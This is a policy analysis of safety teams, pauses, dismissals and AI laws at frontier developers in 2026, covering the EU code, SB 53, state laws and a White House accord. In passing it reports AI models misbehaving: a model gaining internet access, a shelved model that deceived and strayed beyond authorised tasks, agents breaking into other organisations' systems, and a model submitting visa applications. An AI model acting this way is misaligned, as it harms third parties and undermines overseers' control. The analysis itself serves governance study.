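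OpenAI had promised in that framework to halt development at the Critical level until it had adequate safeguards. The pause therefore looks like a company obeying a fairly specific rule it had written for itself, which is how management-based regulation should work. But according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI said it was also revising the framework, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. The revision could make the rule stricter or looser, and if it becomes looser, safety staff will have less to cite in the next dispute.

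OpenAI stopped work again from 20 September to 1 October, this time pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. It reported this in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which also describes new reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release. These reviews could close a gap in the earlier process. OpenAI had told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers finished their safety tests on a model only after OpenAI's own staff were already using it widely.

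During the second pause, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

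A cancelled launch is the kind of evidence that the first section described as the clearest sign of decision power, and this one came during intense competition. How much it reveals about the safety function depends on who wanted to launch. If product executives were ready to launch in October and the safety staff prevailed, the function was powerful. But executives who cared only about sales might also have shelved the model, because a model that deceives its users and ignores limits is a poor product, and another incident after the Hugging Face break-in would have been very embarrassing.

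Some safety staff now have the more routine power to pause individual experiments. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes a monitoring system that is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. Likely violations of critical security boundaries go to the safety, security and research teams, which OpenAI expects to pause the activity. Stopping an experiment is easier than stopping a launch because less money depends on it. It may also be more useful if the worst accidents happen inside the company, as the Hugging Face break-in did.

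### Three dismissals

On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and gave no further details.

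The researchers give a different account. Chan reports that Korbak said he was dismissed over how he had communicated with METR, the evaluation organisation OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring, and the researchers' letter said he had carefully removed sensitive details from what he shared. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

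As with Paul Moore at HBOS, outsiders can't tell who is right. An AI developer has good reasons to keep some information even from safety organisations, because details of a model's weaknesses could help an attacker. Someone who works on safety can break a reasonable rule. But applying the same rule strictly could discourage the conversations that make an outside investigation useful.

The Future of Life Institute had found a gap in this area three months earlier, when it scored each company's whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria. OpenAI received full marks for banning retaliation and for telling staff about outside reporting channels. But it received 0 for protecting staff who report AI risks to outside safety bodies and regulators, while Anthropic and Google each received 10. A zero may mean only that the institute found no such protection in the documents it had. Even so,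 an OpenAI researcher who was unsure how much to tell an outside evaluator would have found little in the policy to rely on.

The three fired researchers addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). They wrote that communications about the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". If that is true, the dismissals could weaken the safety function by more than the loss of three people, because the Safety Advisory Group depends on staff being willing to report bad news. One way to find out would be for the board's Safety and Security Committee to conduct an independent review and publish the findings.

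The pauses and the dismissals are compatible, because a company's leaders may take safety seriously enough to stop a training run and still insist on deciding who talks about it. Of the four qualities, OpenAI's safety function appears to have gained computing power and some decision power in 2026, but its staff may have lost independence.

### Anthropic's officer and trust

Anthropic's responsible scaling officer is the clearest example of a senior safety post. The officer oversees the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. The officer's duties include approving decisions to develop or release a model, making sure the policy has enough resources, reviewing major contracts and receiving reports of violations. Staff can report the officer's own conduct to a board member.

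Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 75% for having an executive risk officer. No other company scored above 25%, and the median was 0%. But they couldn't tell whether the officer belonged to the "first line", the managers who make decisions, or the "second line", the staff who check and challenge them. The officer seems to do both jobs. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, who succeeded another co-founder. Nobody at Anthropic could easily ignore someone of that rank. But a co-founder owns part of the company, and a chief scientist helps build the models the officer must judge. European regulators found the same conflict of interest among privacy officers in top management.

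The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to provide the independence that the officer lacks. Its five members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors. The trust can select and remove a growing share of the company's directors, eventually a majority. Anthropic also sends the trust its risk reports and the decisions that follow from them. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear whether the trust could veto such a decision. Its main power is to replace directors, which is an indirect and slow way to stop an imminent launch. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the arrangement.

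#### The pause commitment

Anthropic's policy used to commit the company to pause training if its safeguards were inadequate for a model's abilities. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the industry should do, and replaces some firm commitments with public goals.

Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on without strong safeguards, the world could end up less safe, because the least careful companies would set the pace. It also thought that one company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards without help from governments. Stelling and colleagues, who criticise other developers for weakening their frameworks without explanation, note that Anthropic explained its reasons at length.

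Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute were much less sympathetic. One thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Several worried that if each company's promise depends on what its competitors do, every company can cite the others as a reason to lower its standards. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their pause commitments.

The change was smaller than it may seem, because under the earlier policy Anthropic could already lower its required safeguards if a competitor had developed the same dangerous abilities without equivalent protection. A developer that expected to be behind or level with its rivals could have used that clause quite often.

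The change probably matters most to safety staff when they argue with colleagues. Black's example of the blocked fire exit applies here. An officer who could once say "our policy requires us to stop" now has to show that stopping is worthwhile given what OpenAI and Google are doing, which is a harder argument to win when colleagues want to meet a launch date. Anthropic did add one protection by requiring both the board and the trust to approve the risk report if a comparison with competitors plays a major part in a decision to go ahead. The trust's members, at least, have no shares that would rise in value with an early release.

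When OpenAI paused training in August, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. That may be true, but a company whose safety staff were unable to obtain a pause would say the same thing. The absence of a pause at Anthropic is consistent with either explanation.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Z.ai

It is harder to find out who could stop a release at the other companies. Google DeepMind's framework used to name three councils that might review the company's response to a dangerous model. The third version instead refers to an "appropriate governance function". The councils may still meet and have as much influence as before. But if Google DeepMind released a model over the objections of its safety researchers, an outsider would no longer know which body to ask about the release.

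Google DeepMind was also the only company to tell the Future of Life Institute that it had fully implemented its framework. Anthropic and Meta said they had implemented most of theirs, and OpenAI said the work was in progress. These answers may reflect differences in what the frameworks promise more than differences between the companies, because a promise that an appropriate body will review a decision is easier to fulfil than a promise to give a named officer enough staff.

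At Meta, the Chief AI Officer supervises the whole process of testing and safeguarding models and approves their release. A Director of Alignment and Risk runs the process day to day. Either can ask for more tests or safeguards. Safety concerns can therefore reach a very senior executive, but that executive also leads Meta's work on building AI, so a director who wants to delay a model has to persuade someone whose success depends on it.

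xAI assigns owners to particular risks but identifies nobody who decides on a release. Its framework allows for the possibility that a model's benefits outweigh the risks that a test has revealed, so a bad result need not delay anything. Stelling and colleagues compared xAI's framework of August 2025 with a draft from that February, and found that "would" had become "may" in several places. An employee who wanted xAI to call in outside testers could have quoted the draft. The final version leaves it to the company.

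The size of a safety team proves little about what it can stop. Z.ai is the only one of the six developers with a published headcount, and it told the Future of Life Institute that it could withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours and had rehearsed an emergency. But it has no published safety framework, its safety team works on immediate problems with products, and no public evidence shows whether that team could delay a release. DeepSeek, a better-known Chinese developer, discloses even less.

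### How outsiders score these arrangements

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% to 100%, and two researchers reviewed the scores that others had proposed. The Future of Life Institute had seven experts grade companies from A to F in six areas. Each expert could decide how to weigh the evidence within an area.

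| Developer | Framework score, overall (December 2025) | Framework score, risk governance | Safety Index grade, overall (July 2026) | Safety Index grade, governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | C+ | B |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | C | C- |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | F | F |
| Z.ai | No framework | No framework | D- | F |

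The median framework score for all twelve companies was 18%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The gap was widest in risk governance, where such a company would have scored 75% but the median was 20%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies already know from other industries how to set up risk officers and board committees, but mostly haven't.

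The scores rate companies' written frameworks, not how powerful their safety teams are or whether they follow the frameworks. The method also gives lower scores for discretionary wording such as "may consider". This is reasonable if frameworks are meant to let outsiders hold companies to their word, but it means that the scores can't help to test whether flexible rules work better. Anthropic's score predates the company's change to its pause commitment. SaferAI had also helped to write the framework of G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates that came second in risk governance with 38%.

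Three of the four indicators behind the Safety Index's governance grade concern whistleblowing. They are useful evidence about independence, but readers can learn little from Anthropic's B about whether its risk officer can stop a launch. Some indicators elsewhere in the Index reflect the institute's own interests. Companies get credit for answering its questionnaire and for endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, which the institute organised. The institute also acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell it.

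Anthropic and OpenAI lead both ratings, but this is weaker confirmation than it appears because the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence when it assessed frameworks. The ratings differ on Google DeepMind, which came third in the Index but scored slightly below Meta on its framework. The Index also counts safety research and testing, at which Google DeepMind does well, so a company can evidently employ good safety researchers without disclosing what power they have.

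### Functions older than the laws

Most of these arrangements existed before any binding law on frontier AI applied. Anthropic had a responsible scaling officer and had announced its trust by the end of 2023. OpenAI created its Safety Advisory Group that same year and its board committee in 2024. The European and Californian duties came later, so they could not have directly caused the companies to create these bodies.

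The founders' beliefs are one alternative explanation, and may be why Anthropic has a risk officer and xAI doesn't, even though both are Californian companies with the same duties under state law. Former OpenAI employees who were worried about safety founded Anthropic in 2021, and the company still says it began as a safety research laboratory.

Staff have also made demands. After several safety researchers left OpenAI in 2024, the company dropped agreements that stopped former employees from criticising it, and current and former staff of several developers published a letter asking for a right to warn the public. AI researchers are scarce and can easily find other jobs, so a company that wants to keep them may give them a safety committee they trust. Like the departments in Hickson's theory, these researchers have bargaining power because they are hard to replace, but their power comes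 from the labour market rather than the wording of a statute.

Reputation also matters. The Future of Life Institute openly intends its grades to pressure companies. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, governments obtained voluntary promises from developers to publish safety frameworks, with no penalty for failing to do so. Twelve of the 18 companies that made the promise had published one by the time of SaferAI's assessment. The six that had not included Z.ai and the French company Mistral.

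Companies may also have been preparing for laws they expected. The EU had been negotiating its AI Act since 2021, and a developer that already had a safety framework could hope that legislators would copy it. That would be an early form of the process Edelman described, in which firms' own practices come to define the law. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how its practices matched the new Californian and European requirements. It kept its existing framework as the foundation and said that some of its practices went further than the law required.

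But voluntary arrangements are easier to abandon. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted the weaker pause commitments as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, had already blamed a lack of regulation for the companies' poor grades in the previous edition of the Index (Fortune, 2025). Even if a committee is older than a law, the law might make it harder to abolish when a competitor moves ahead.

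## What do AI laws ask for, and have they changed safety teams?

AI laws have many provisions on tests, documents and deadlines, but only a few lines in each deal with who should manage risk inside a developer, what resources those people need and how independent they must be. Those lines matter because a legislature could use them to strengthen a safety function directly, instead of hoping that a vague duty will do so.

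### A short European law and a longer code

The EU's AI Act sets out its extra duties for developers of the most capable models in one article. They must evaluate their models, "assess and mitigate" systemic risks (those that could cause harm on a large scale), report serious incidents and maintain an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. The article doesn't mention a safety officer or a safety team, and the Act leaves developers to decide how to organize themselves to meet these duties.

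The Safety and Security chapter of the code of practice adds the detail. Signing it is voluntary. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that a developer that declines, as Meta did, must still show that it obeys the Act by "alternative adequate means", and may receive more requests for information.

The code requires signatories to divide responsibility for systemic risk across the company, and describes one arrangement that is presumed to be good enough. In that arrangement, a board committee oversees the work, and the executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks their own work creates. At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the process, and must not also run research or product development. Someone else, such as the head of internal audit, checks that the arrangement works. This comes close to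 mandating specific roles, but a signatory may organise itself differently if it can defend its choice.

The rule about the monitoring executive is the most specific provision on independence in any of these texts, and it fits some companies badly. Anthropic made its chief science officer its responsible scaling officer. Unless a different executive does the monitoring, Anthropic can't rely on the presumption and would have to persuade the European AI Office that its arrangement is adequate.

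The code is much vaguer about resources. The board must make sure that risk staff get people, money, information and computing power "appropriate" to the risks. Signatories must also let staff challenge decisions, and must give those who assess risk enough independence to judge it honestly. These duties cover most of the qualities that make a safety function strong. But because the code sets no numerical minimum, a developer with 20 testers and one with 200 could both call their resources appropriate.

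### One line in California's law

California's SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover ten subjects, from testing to cybersecurity. One of them is how the company approaches "instituting internal governance practices" to ensure it carries out the rest. The statute doesn't require an officer, a minimum staff or a reporting line. A developer could write that its chief executive decides everything after hearing from colleagues, and the law would then require it to follow that procedure.

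SB 53 is more specific about employees who raise concerns. A large developer must have a "reasonable internal process" through which risk staff can report dangers anonymously. It must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter. The company may not punish risk staff for taking serious concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their managers, or colleagues with the power to investigate.

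Outside evaluators aren't on that list. A California researcher in a dispute like Tomek Korbak's with OpenAI could not rely on this protection merely because METR was investigating a safety incident. The law protects risk staff who report to the government, but it leaves their contact with independent experts to company policy.

New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois statute largely copy California's approach. Kodama and Chen note that New York requires more detailed frameworks and faster incident reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that Illinois strengthened the duties concerning internal whistleblower reports. Of these requirements, Illinois's yearly audit examines a company's internal workings most closely. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must assess internal controls,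 have expertise in the safety of frontier models and be free of financial conflicts. The developer must then publish a summary and a redacted report.

The table sorts the main duties into the four kinds of law.

| Duty | Where it appears | Kind of law | What the developer has to interpret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess and mitigate systemic risks | EU AI Act | Open-ended mandate | How much mitigation is enough |
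| Divide responsibility among the board, executives and staff | EU code | Role mandate that allows alternatives | Which other arrangements are suitable |
| Give risk staff people, money and computing power | EU code | Open-ended mandate | "Appropriate" |
| Write, publish and follow a framework | California, New York, Illinois | Management-based regulation | Most of the content, including "internal governance practices" |
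| Run an anonymous reporting channel | California | Mostly a prescriptive rule | "Reasonable" |
| Report incidents by a deadline | EU code and all three states | Prescriptive rule | Whether an event counts as an incident |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | Illinois | Prescriptive rule | "Substantial compliance" |

Researchers therefore can't test the effects of vague law by treating these statutes as examples of it. If a developer appointed an independent risk executive next year, the European code's fairly specific description of that job would explain the appointment better than the vagueness of Article 55.

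### Fines of very different sizes

| Text | Largest fine | Who enforces it | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission, through its AI Office | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | State attorney general | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | State attorney general | January 2027 |
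| Illinois's statute | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | State attorney general | January 2027, audits January 2028 |
| White House accord | None | Nobody | Signed September 2026 |

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms that only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law. The state fines are small relative to large developers' revenue. A developer just over California's $500 million revenue threshold for a "large" developer would be fined at most 0.2% of its annual revenue for one violation. A company with €10 billion in annual revenue could face a European fine of €300 million.

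In the economic model of uncertain standards, fines as small as the states' give a firm little reason to take more care. Suppose delaying a launch by a month costs a developer $50 million. A $1 million fine would hardly affect its decision whether to delay, even if it were certain to pay the fine. The model gives more reason to expect a response to European law, provided developers believe the AI Office will use its powers.

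Lawsuits may add to the pressure in California. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, in which the claimants accuse OpenAI of violating a California computer crime law. They cite SB 53 to argue that OpenAI can't excuse itself by saying its agents acted autonomously. If courts accept that kind of argument, SB 53 could cost developers far more through private lawsuits than through its own fines. Anthropic has already warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

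### A voluntary accord with dates

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed a two-page accord with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the companies promised four layers of protection: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord had no enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding".

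The accord's broadest promise was to have "robust internal controls". But it also called for each company to "empower an internal team" and designate the board committee, according to the text quoted at length in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. The accord named these roles from the start and gave no deadline for them.

The deadlines came on 3 December, after the companies met the White House's AI task force. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, says the companies agreed to set up an internal team and appoint an outside auditor by 31 December, both to check how safe their models are. They also promised minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. By the same date, each company "will aim" to have a board committee review its compliance.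 SpaceX, which now owns xAI, attended in its place.

Because the accord's promise names a team and a date, the accord would be a simpler explanation than the open-ended duties in Europe and California for any safety team that appeared in the last weeks of 2026. If researchers count more safety staff in 2027, the increase may therefore not be due to vague law. The accord works like a role mandate, except that the pressure to comply comes from politics and reputation instead of a court.

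xAI may be the most informative case. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there in mid-2026, although European duties had applied to it since August 2025 and Californian ones since January. If xAI announces its first clearly identified safety team around the deadline, that would suggest that a specific request succeeded where open-ended duties had not. xAI might also have been building a team privately, or reacting to the break-ins that alarmed the whole industry.

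At the other companies, the December promise may change little. OpenAI and Anthropic already have safety teams and could point to one of them to fulfill it. The September text described a team that checks whether controls work, which is a job for people who don't run those controls. The December wording mentions only a team to monitor model safety and specifies no size, budget, reporting line or power to delay a release. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

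### Changes on paper

Companies' responses to the laws are easiest to see in their documents. In December 2025, two weeks before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the new duties and said its older Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. OpenAI instead explained how its existing practices met the new requirements.

Anthropic separates what the law can enforce from what the company hopes to do. The pause commitment it dropped in February 2026 was in its voluntary policy. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change to its legal framework, but it doesn't forbid the change. Anthropic's long explanation for dropping the commitment could reflect a habit the law encouraged, or just how it has usually handled its policy.

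Some frameworks became vaguer around the time the European duties took effect in August 2025. xAI published the looser final version of its framework that month, and Google DeepMind stopped naming its review councils in its framework a month later.

A law that binds companies to their own frameworks can make their promises more enforceable, but it can also give them a reason to promise less and use vaguer wording. A developer that promises to consult a named council before every release breaks the law if it forgets once, while a violation is much harder to prove if it promised only "appropriate review." Two examples can't establish that the law had this effect, since competition was also pushing developers to weaken their commitments, and OpenAI had loosened its framework earlier in 2025.

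In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI answered that the safeguards applied only to models that combined high cyber ability with the capacity to work autonomously for long periods, but conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. SB 53 had left OpenAI to write the rule, and OpenAI then had to interpret it. That ambiguity gave someone at OpenAI more influence, but the public exchange doesn't reveal whether it was a safety researcher, a lawyer or a product manager.

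Developers can also get their interpretation of the rules from outside the company. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a model document that any company may copy. A key shows which passages come from the European code, which from SB 53 and which from neither. The document turns broad duties into numbers, for example by treating a model as a serious cyber risk if the model can solve, half of the time, challenges that take a typical expert eight hours. METR warns that the document may not comply fully with either text, and doesn't believe following it would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

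A small developer could adopt most of a free template in an afternoon. The template makes the staff who interpret the law easier to replace, at least for writing the document, which weakens the bargaining power that resource dependence theory predicts they will have. The company would still need capable staff to run the tests.

### Changes in staff and authority

There is much less evidence that the laws changed who works on safety or what they can stop. OpenAI did advertise for a head of preparedness in December 2025, days before SB 53 took effect, at a salary of $555,000 plus shares. But Sam Altman attributed the opening to models' effects on mental health and their growing ability to find security flaws. OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic for the post in February 2026.

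A single appointment is weak evidence about a whole safety function, and this one also only moved a senior safety specialist from Anthropic to OpenAI. If laws lead developers to compete for the same few experts, salaries and titles could rise at every company without much increase in the total amount of safety work.

The evidence about safety teams' authority is mixed. OpenAI's two pauses and its shelved model suggest that safety concerns can stop valuable work. But Duball describes a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored staff worries about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had signed the European code, which asks companies to let staff challenge decisions about risk. If the report is right, letting staff raise concerns didn't ensure that OpenAI acted on them.

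Incident reports are also inconclusive evidence of whether AI laws have changed safety teams. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed incidents. These disclosures may show that safety staff now have enough influence to insist on openness. But more capable models may just cause more incidents, and a company has little choice about disclosing one if the victim already knows.

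SB 53 wouldn't necessarily require such reports. Most of its reporting categories involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already begun. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to subvert its controls, but this doesn't count in a test designed to provoke deception. An agent that breaks into another company's servers during an ordinary test could fall outside every category. California won't publish its first anonymous summary of the reports it has received until 2027, so outsiders can't yet compare companies' private reports with their public admissions.

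In October, the federal government's task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) traces the order to an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications. Developers might now report more because of the White House's threat, and that increase could easily be mistaken for an effect of SB 53.

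*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., November 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, describes California's SB 53 as a law that lets companies design their own risk management and allows the government to verify the results. Ziosi and colleagues think the law's main purpose is to produce evidence for later policy. Their report is a guide to carrying out the law, including how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. It was not meant to measure whether safety teams grew or gained authority in the law's first year.

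One of the report's authors has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another author now works at the California agency that receives the incident reports. Developers evidently value people who understand the law. Whether these recruits strengthen a developer's safety team or its lobbying depends on their roles, which can't be inferred from the employer alone.

### Models used only inside the company

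A developer can use a model internally for months before selling it, or never sell it. Such a model might write most of the company's code, run experiments and help train its successor. If it has dangerous abilities or escapes its controls, the harm can begin before there is a launch for a safety team to block.

European law is weakest here. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". The Commission's guidelines narrow the gap by counting a model's life from the start of its main training run, so a developer that later sells a model has duties from early in its development. It is less clear whether the Act covers a powerful model that the developer keeps for its own research. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers thought the research exemption meant the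 Act did not cover recent break-ins during testing.

California's law covers more, requiring a developer's framework to explain how the developer manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model will get around its overseers. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it proposes, the developer must send the state "a summary of any assessment" of the catastrophic risk from internal use. In Illinois, developers will send similar summaries to the state's emergency management agency, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

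These duties could give safety staff influence earlier, because somebody has to write the summary and executives may ask for changes before it goes to the state. But the developer decides how thorough the assessment is. A short assessment makes a short summary, and only an official with technical knowledge would notice what was missing. A firm that prefers not to look, like the one Coglianese and Lazer describe, could avoid a careful study of internal use because it might reveal a problem that is expensive to fix.

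### When employers decide whether a law applies

New York City's Local Law 144 leaves firms to judge for themselves whether they are covered. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion decisions have had to commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and notify candidates. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. The fines are small, at up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones.

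The duties are fairly prescriptive, but the scope is open to interpretation. The law applies only if a tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that tells managers to treat the output as one factor among several can decide the law doesn't apply, and it doesn't have to publish its reasoning.

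Lucas Wright and colleagues tested the result in *Null Compliance* (2024). Student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as job applicants might, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit. An outsider can't tell from a missing report whether an employer is breaking the law, because some employers don't use such tools and others may have decided that theirs fall outside the law. The paper calls this "null compliance".

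A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found that the city was doing little to detect violations. The responsible department had received only two complaints in two years, and the city's telephone service misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about such tools. The department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

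Local Law 144 is a poor test of whether vague laws lead companies to build stronger internal functions, because nobody counted the staff employers hired to comply. It is better evidence of when a vague law does little. An employer that could interpret the law as not applying to it, and faced a small fine from a department that rarely checked, had no reason to pay for powerful staff to interpret the law.

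Frontier AI developers have less room to decide that a law doesn't cover them. SB 53 defines its coverage by computing power and revenue, and it is widely known roughly which companies qualify. But a company still has to judge whether a model has reached a threshold in its framework or whether an event was a critical incident. OpenAI made this kind of judgement when it interpreted its safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. An outsider who saw no safeguards and no incident report would be in much the same position as the student investigators.

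### Why nobody can run a clean before-and-after test

The European duties took effect a year before regulators could enforce them. That gap offered the best chance of such a test, because researchers could in principle have compared safety teams before and after fines became possible.

News of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's two pauses and the White House accord all came between July and early October 2026. A larger safety team at OpenAI in October could have been a response to any of these events, or to models more dangerous than those of a year earlier, rather than to AI laws.

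European enforcement was also only starting. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, perhaps before the end of the month. Until developers see how the Commission treats the first cases, they can only guess at the expected penalty, so their behaviour in these months may be weak evidence of how they will behave later.

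The "before" period is also hard to define, because companies saw the AI Act coming and several helped to shape the code. If researchers started counting in 2025, a developer that appointed risk staff in 2024 to prepare would look unaffected by the law, while one that waited until the last moment would look strongly affected, even if both ended up with the same team.

Researchers also lack a good comparison group. Nearly every leading Western developer faces both European and Californian duties, and the exceptions differ from the rest in other important ways. Researchers could follow companies as their revenue passes $500 million, when California's stricter duties begin. But a company growing that quickly would probably hire more safety staff whatever the law required, and only a few companies will pass the threshold in any year.

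Even a well-designed comparison would need figures on safety staff and the releases they delayed, which developers seldom or never publish. The Illinois audits could eventually supply some of this information, because auditors will have to examine internal controls every year. But the audits start in 2028, after California's law has applied for two years, and there will be no equivalent audits of the same companies from before any of these laws existed.

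## Should AI law set goals, prescribe steps or require a safety officer?

Legislatures are writing AI laws years before the Illinois audits can show which kind works, so they have to rely on argument and on comparisons with other industries. The scholars advising them use different slogans, but nearly all want developers to keep some discretion and want somebody outside the company to check how they use it. They disagree mainly about whether outsiders can do that job and how far a law should depend on companies' own safety staff.

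### Principles first, rules later

Schuett and colleagues would start with a broad legal duty, such as reducing the risks from frontier models to an acceptable level. Researchers don't yet know which safeguards work best, so a legislature that prescribed today's methods might lock in poor ones. Developers employ many of the leading safety researchers, and a broad duty gives these companies a reason to invent better methods. They would gain little by improving on a method the law required them to use.

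The proposal also depends on close oversight. Regulators would have powers to demand information and correct bad practice, and some might work permanently in developers' offices. Before releasing a model, a developer might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the model is safe enough. Some requirements could be exact from the beginning, such as the kinds of information a developer must report, but others, such as checks on training data, should stay general because the dangers are still poorly understood. Regulators would write more rules as they gained expertise.

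American nuclear regulation began with concrete rules written by in-house experts and later became more principle-based. Schuett and colleagues think detailed rules might also suit AI if good safety measures already existed, people outside the companies could improve on them, and legal certainty was a main policy aim. Such rules could list permitted training methods, ban particular abilities or cap the computing power that goes into a model. In 2024 they didn't think these conditions held.

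Their argument depends on regulators finding it easier to judge a company's methods than to write detailed rules. That sounds plausible, since an official may spot a weak safety case without knowing how to make a better one. But many American meat inspectors couldn't judge plants' hazard plans, and an AI regulator with the same problem might accept whatever a confident developer submitted.

The later move to rules may also never happen, because companies used to discretion will lobby to keep it. A legislature could reduce this risk by setting a deadline for the regulator to write rules or explain publicly why it hasn't.

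### A plan the company has to follow

Coglianese and Crum prefer management-based regulation and give an example of how a fixed rule can fail. A law might ban developers from using any data about race. A model could still discriminate through postcodes, which often correlate with race, and the ban might make it harder for the developer to notice the discrimination.

They accept fixed tests for narrow products. A car's AI-assisted brakes, for instance, should pass the same test as any other brakes. A general-purpose model has no single job to test, but they would still allow a few exact rules on top of the plan. For example, the law could require a chatbot to give details of a crisis line to anyone who asks how to harm themselves.

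Coglianese and Crum would also demand more of a developer whose models had already caused trouble. The developer might have to monitor its models more often, disclose more test results, or get the regulator's approval for its plan. This would help with the problem of how a flexible law should treat companies that aren't leaders, which the privacy interviews left open. It also fits Short and Toffel's finding that plants with poor records were less likely to keep their promises to police themselves.

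*Regulatory Markets* (2023) describes almost all Western regulation of AI so far, mandatory or voluntary, as management-based. In practice, then, most legislatures have to decide how closely anyone will examine companies' plans. Coglianese and Crum warn that without audits and continuing oversight, companies may merely "go through the motions". Their proposal, like that of Schuett and colleagues, therefore needs outsiders capable of checking what companies do.

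### Auditors and evaluators inside the company

A law could require a developer to appoint a chief safety officer. Two recent proposals focus more on the people who would check that officer's work.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a department like those in banks and listed companies. Its head, the chief audit executive, reports to the board, and its staff can see internal records that most outsiders can't. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was checking developers' governance as a whole, though outside organisations tested particular models or certified a company's information security.

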